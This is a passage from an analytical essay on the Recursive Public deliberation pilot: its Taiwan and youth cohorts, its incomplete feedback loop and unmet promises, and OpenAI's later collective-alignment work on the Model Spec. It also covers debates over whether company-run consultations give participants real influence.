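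The most divisive statement was about a stand-up comedian who uses AI to write jokes about LGBTQ people. Another was about whether a GPT model in China should exclude politically sensitive keywords, and 32% of voters gave no opinion on it. Two people at the meeting explained why they had passed on some statements. One said the answer depended on conditions the statement did not mention, and the other said the issues were too complex for a sentence or two. So a pass can be a considered view, which makes it harder to justify leaving passes out of the percentages.

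### The meeting in Taiwan

Attendees included a legislator, officials from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, lawyers, academics and technology workers, as well as people from organisations for Indigenous students, marriage migrants, LGBTQ people, women and judicial reform. The organisers invited OpenAI, but no representative attended. The organisers had grouped the Polis statements into three topics for discussion, which focused on the statements that had divided voters.

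Devine and colleagues report that most participants wanted new rules on data use and privacy to deal with AI but disagreed about where to set the limits. A participant from the medical field objected to a ban on using customers' data, because a medical model would need records such as health insurance data and pathology reports. Another, who had developed surveillance AI, pointed out that Taipei publishes its street camera footage and encourages developers to use it, though passersby don't know that it does. Others asked how people could withdraw consent after a company had trained a model on their data. The legislator suggested defining privacy by the harm that would follow if information got out, since AI could make the same information more dangerous than before. Cui writes that participants found Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act inadequate for AI.

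The reported consensus on bias and discrimination was that AI companies should not decide what counts as biased. Several speakers said this explicitly, and one said that Facebook had removed acceptable posts under pressure to police hate speech. Participants could not agree on who should decide instead. An official from the digital ministry, speaking personally, doubted that governments should and thought courts would be too slow. A human rights worker said that companies are still responsible for preventing their products from violating human rights.

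Participants disagreed about whether AI should refuse requests involving the comedian's jokes. An Indigenous student said that comedians have large audiences and that their stereotypes can spread quickly, especially among students who are not taught to check what they read online. Other participants preferred a warning to a refusal, because a researcher might need examples of hateful speech to study it, and the AI could not tell the researcher from someone who merely claimed to be one. A professor added that political satire can sound offensive while criticising the prejudice it repeats.

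The report says participants debated whether models should adapt to local culture at all, but most thought users should be able to switch the output. The transcript contains little evidence of that consensus. One participant proposed a switch for choosing local content or the culture of a particular place. Others had related ideas, such as showing several viewpoints or letting communities write their own moderation rules, as on Taiwan's bulletin boards. But nobody addressed the switch itself when the moderator asked for responses, and there was no vote. Participants could also comment in shared notes and an online question tool, so the analysts may have found more support there.

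The arguments for and against localisation were clearer. One participant said that an image generator that shows only white Western gowns when asked for wedding clothes is less useful in Taiwan, so some localisation is easy to justify. Localisation is harder to justify for human rights because they are supposed to be universal. Another participant warned that respecting "local" norms in China would mean following government censorship rules that Chinese citizens had never been able to choose.

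### Does agreement disappear when the questions get narrower?

Devine and colleagues infer that the public largely agrees on broad questions of AI governance but may disagree on narrower decisions. They say research by the Collective Intelligence Project with Anthropic supports this. The inference is plausible, since people can all support transparency while disagreeing about what a company must publish, and they may notice a rule's drawbacks only when someone spells it out.

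But the pilot's totals cannot establish it, because the 79% and the 4% come from different people who voted on different statements. The youth cohort also had only two days and was asked to weigh two values against each other, whereas participants in the agenda-setting round could support every priority. The Taiwan cohort's result also weakens the inference, because that cohort considered the same question as the youth cohort and reached firm consensus on 57% of its statements.

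The question may not have been narrow. According to vTaiwan, Cui, who moderated the Taiwanese meeting, told participants that the question's biggest problem was that it was very abstract and wide-ranging, with few concrete cases. The organisers had to break it down before people could discuss it. In their proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House said they had picked the question partly because it required a comparison between countries. They did not derive it from a priority that participants had already agreed on.

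Comparisons within a cohort are more informative, but their results are mixed. The Taiwanese results fit the inference fairly well, since people supported openness and privacy in general but divided over the comedian and medical records. In the youth cohort, however, the more specific statement about women's rights produced a large majority, while the vaguer one about religious traditions came closest to an even split.

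A better test would put broad and narrow questions to the same people. Of the 81 people who took a side, 75 wanted laws and regulation to ensure transparency in AI use. The team could, for example, have asked those 81 whether developers should have to publish their training data, and whether that should still apply if the data contained trade secrets or personal information.

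## Did the outputs feed new deliberations or influence any decision?

The pilot only partly tested recursion. Participants received summaries of their discussions, and the Taiwan cohort used Polis, held a meeting, and then returned to Polis. But no cohort debated a question that came from another cohort's discussion, and nobody appears to have traced a decision by OpenAI or a government to the results. Devine and colleagues partly acknowledge the first limitation, writing that they would need a longer project to "truly test how outputs from one process can feed into another".

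### Links between the rounds

Analysts summarised the Polis votes and returned the summaries to participants, which was the simplest way to link the results to further deliberation. Devine and colleagues give good reasons for this: participants can check a summary for mistakes, say whether they still agree with it, and compare their position with another community's. But the report records no corrections, repeat votes or comparisons, so the summaries may only have told people how the exercise turned out. Corrections would have been useful, because Claude's summary of the youth deliberation contained impossible totals.

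The Taiwan cohort came closest to a full loop, since its Polis results supplied the topics for the meeting and more people joined online afterwards. Devine and colleagues count 36 late participants, but 188 people had voted by the day of the meeting and the cohort's final total was 212, only 24 more. Polis had 75 statements both on the day of the meeting and in the final report. If both counts are right, the latecomers voted on the same statements as everyone before them, and nothing said at the meeting became a new statement, though the proposal to let users switch an AI's output between cultures would have been easy to put to a vote.

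The team could also have connected the cohorts by using one group's most divisive statements to start the next group's discussion. Devine and colleagues do not report doing this, even for the youth and Taiwan cohorts, which discussed the same question.

The agenda-setting round was designed to feed into the deep dive but did not, because vTaiwan and Chatham House had chosen the deep-dive question when they applied for the grant. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, mistakenly write that the deep dive took up one of the priorities from the first round. None of the nine clusters from that round was about human rights and local culture, the subject of the deep dive, and the nearest finding, that regulation should reflect several moral traditions, was a point of agreement. If the team had followed its own method, it might have held the deep dive on international governance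 or the pursuit of superintelligence.

Devine and colleagues left several other features for later. They wanted software that would detect new agenda items and immediately suggest questions for a narrower deliberation on each. They also wanted machine translation, so that groups could deliberate in their own languages and still compare results. A year after the pilot, Talk to the City still could not provide the recursive loop.

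The applicants had promised to measure how consensus changed over time. They could have done this without new technology by having the same people vote on the same statements twice. The final report contains no such comparison, so it cannot show whether seeing the first results changed anyone's mind.

A deliberation without an end date also needs people to run it. The applicants expected to spend about 80% of the grant on the technology and facilitation team, 15% on events and publishing, and 5% on digital infrastructure. They hoped the work would outlast the grant, but vTaiwan depended on volunteers. In June 2024 mySociety (2024), the charity behind the TICTeC conference, advertised Lin's talk on the project as describing a framework for discussion that "continuously evolves with new inputs". The team aimed to build such a framework, but the pilot did not achieve this.

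### Promised and delivered outputs

The application promised five outputs. The final report accounts for some of them:

| Promised | In the final report |
|---|---|
| A working Recursive Public, connecting participants, experts and eventually decision-makers in a continuing deliberation | Three cohorts deliberated, but the process did not continue from one to the next |
| A declaration of values made by the participants | Priorities and points of agreement, as summarised by analysts and language models |
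| A 5,000-word report on the deliberations | The report itself |
| A 4,000-word "provocation paper" on using AI in democratic processes | Some discussion of the subject, but no mention of a separate paper |
| A livestreamed public event in the last quarter of 2023 | No mention |

The team may have published the paper and held the event separately. It seems to have done some of the groundwork for the paper, because OpenAI mentions roundtables where the team found stakeholders interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but cautious about how much power to give these systems and their developers.

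A declaration would have mattered more than a summary because participants would have read and endorsed it. Without one, OpenAI received the team's interpretation of the votes, and participants had no text of their own to hold the company to.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had the power to act on some of the results by changing its own models. But unlike the Taiwanese officials in vTaiwan's earlier cases, it had not promised to respond to the results.

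OpenAI published its lessons from the grant programme in January 2024. It named Recursive Public twice, both times to make a point about process, but did not discuss the priorities participants had chosen. It also announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers, who would build a system for collecting public views on how models should behave and encoding them into the models. The team would also run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

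Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, described its progress that April in a talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). Lee called the grant programme the team's starting point and said the team was incorporating several of the prototypes into OpenAI's development and deployment processes. Lee described five of the ten projects, but not Recursive Public.

The team's work came to focus on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), the fuller account OpenAI published in August, reports that the company recruited around 1,000 people living in 19 countries and showed each of them five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt,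 participants ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI warned that the figure depends on which model interprets the Spec, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its model's interpretation. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 12 September 2025 version of the Spec included improvements based on this public input.

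Public input did eventually change an OpenAI policy document, but it came from a different exercise in 2025. Participants in that exercise worked alone on prompts that OpenAI had selected, and they did not set an agenda or vote on one another's proposals. OpenAI did not show them the final changes, and it acknowledged that it might have misread what they wanted.

Recursive Public's results would have been hard to use in the same way. The Model Spec covers what a model does in a conversation or during a task, so it is the wrong place for most of what the international cohort asked for, such as payment for training data, environmental risk assessments or a permanent global forum on regulation. Those requests needed to go to legislators or to the people who run AI companies. The deep-dive question was much better suited to the Spec, but the youth cohort had reached little firm consensus on it.

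In 2025, OpenAI wrote that no single default would satisfy everyone where values conflict across cultures. It left the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting a different value system, to future work.

### What became of the feedback loop

In later OpenAI research, participants' input fed a second round of judging, a step the 2023 pilot lacked. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria, covering 986 prompts, by which participants in the same study wanted to judge a model's answers. The researchers then had a language model rewrite some of the answers to better satisfy the criteria, and 685 of the original participants returned to rank the results, along with 297 new people. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's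 combined ranking more often, in about three-quarters of comparisons.

This is recursion in a narrow sense, since people's opinions shaped new material that the same people then judged. But participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so they could not persuade one another. And the returning participants judged chatbot answers, not changes to the Model Spec.

One of the prompts, about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal, is close to the subject of Recursive Public's deep dive. Under the condensed criteria, a response should be culturally sensitive, neither praise nor condemn the practice, and mention how it affects gender equality. This resembles one reading of the youth cohort's votes in 2023, that an AI may adapt its manner to a culture without leaving out people's rights. The resemblance is only suggestive, because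 different people took part and a language model helped to condense the criteria. A concrete case is also easier to judge than the abstract question put to the 2023 cohorts.

### The position in 2026

There has been some continuity in the research, since Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote OpenAI's plan for the Collective Alignment team, also worked on the 2025 study and the CoVal dataset. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was still investing in collective alignment. It credited many past changes to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but did not connect any of them to Recursive Public. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version.

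On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values as well as instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that new sections cover social norms and support for people's own choices. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. This is broadly in line with what some people at the Taiwanese meeting wanted, which was to let users switch an AI's output, but a company could easily adopt adjustable defaults for commercial reasons.

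OpenAI also invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. The invitation is broader than a survey because anyone can respond, but it does not commit the company to answering.

Nobody appears to have traced any change in a model's behaviour to Recursive Public. Even a change to the Spec would not show that a model's behaviour had changed, because OpenAI said in March and October that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The project may have had an indirect influence as one of ten that helped OpenAI start its own research. Lee said the company had worked with the grant teams to learn from them and get going faster. There is no way to separate this team's contribution from those of the other nine.

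### Consultation without power

Critics sometimes call company-funded projects like this one "democracy-washing", meaning that a company uses public participation to look more accountable than it is. Lazar and Manuali mention the charge, citing the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, but they set aside motives and funding and judge the projects by their methods.

Lee's talk suggests that OpenAI's motives were mixed. Lee said that no small group could be trusted to always make the best choices for humanity, but also expected public input to help OpenAI sell its products in more countries and to make severe legislation less likely. A company can have commercial reasons for a consultation and still learn from it. It matters more that in 2023 OpenAI was free to ignore the results if the public wanted something the company didn't.

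This problem also affects consultations run by governments. *From Participatory Experiments to Democratic Infrastructure* (Neblo, Esterling and Lazer, 2026) describes a planning exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which nearly 8,000 residents produced 2,000 ideas and over a million votes. Nobody had specified how any of it would affect the next zoning decision or capital budget. In Fort Collins, Colorado, by contrast, the city council put a citizens' assembly's recommendation on the ballot, and two-thirds of voters approved it. Neblo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting institutions to respond, since citizens have already shown they can deliberate well.

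Their remedy is also a form of recursion, which they call "recursivity" and take from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Citizens describe their problems and goals, officials propose ways to address them, citizens revise their views in response, and the cycle repeats. Devine and colleagues also included decision-makers in their definition of recursion, but the pilot focused on passing information among participants. Under either definition, the missing step was a reply from OpenAI that participants could then discuss, which better summarising software would not have supplied.

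Neblo and colleagues want the law to require public bodies to respond on the record to an assembly's recommendations. Their argument is about elected government and applies only partly to a company, because participants cannot vote out its managers. But a company could promise before a consultation begins to answer each proposal publicly. OpenAI voluntarily published a partial response in 2025, listing the changes it had accepted and some that it had not, but its own staff had first decided which proposals to consider.

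It would have been hard to justify giving the 2023 participants binding power, because they were volunteers with no mandate to decide how ChatGPT should behave for everyone else. That does not excuse the lack of a reply, since explaining a decision to them would not have required giving them control over it.

### Language models in democratic procedures

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because people with conflicting interests need procedures that are fair and transparent. They are more hopeful about using models in the informal discussions through which citizens find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

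They class Recursive Public mainly as an attempt to use language models for summarising, and point out that a summary selects some views and merges others. At the extreme, turning many opinions into a single output amounts to making a decision. The pilot's use of the technology seems fairly safe by this standard, since no formal decision depended on it and analysts also wrote their own summaries. The plan for automated recursion is riskier, because software that chose which new issue deserved a deliberation and then wrote the questions would be setting the agenda, a power the team wanted to give to the public.

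Devine and colleagues expected participants to question the accuracy of AI summaries. They argued that such summaries would be legitimate only if organisers explained how the tool worked and what it had done. In Collective Dialogues, another of OpenAI's grant projects, the public still trusted a process that combined AI with human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote on the resulting policy. A final vote in Recursive Public would have let participants reject a bad summary, and it could have produced the declaration that the applicants had promised.

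The team itself criticized the project's lack of influence. Devine and colleagues wrote that AI governance is also a matter of politics and power, and that future deliberations need a clear connection to outcomes that participants care about. They proposed a second pilot in which young people, experts, company staff and regional groups would consider one decision by an AI company and have limited power over it. They did not say who would choose which decision to consider. If the company did, participants would gain some influence over the decision but lose the power to set the agenda.
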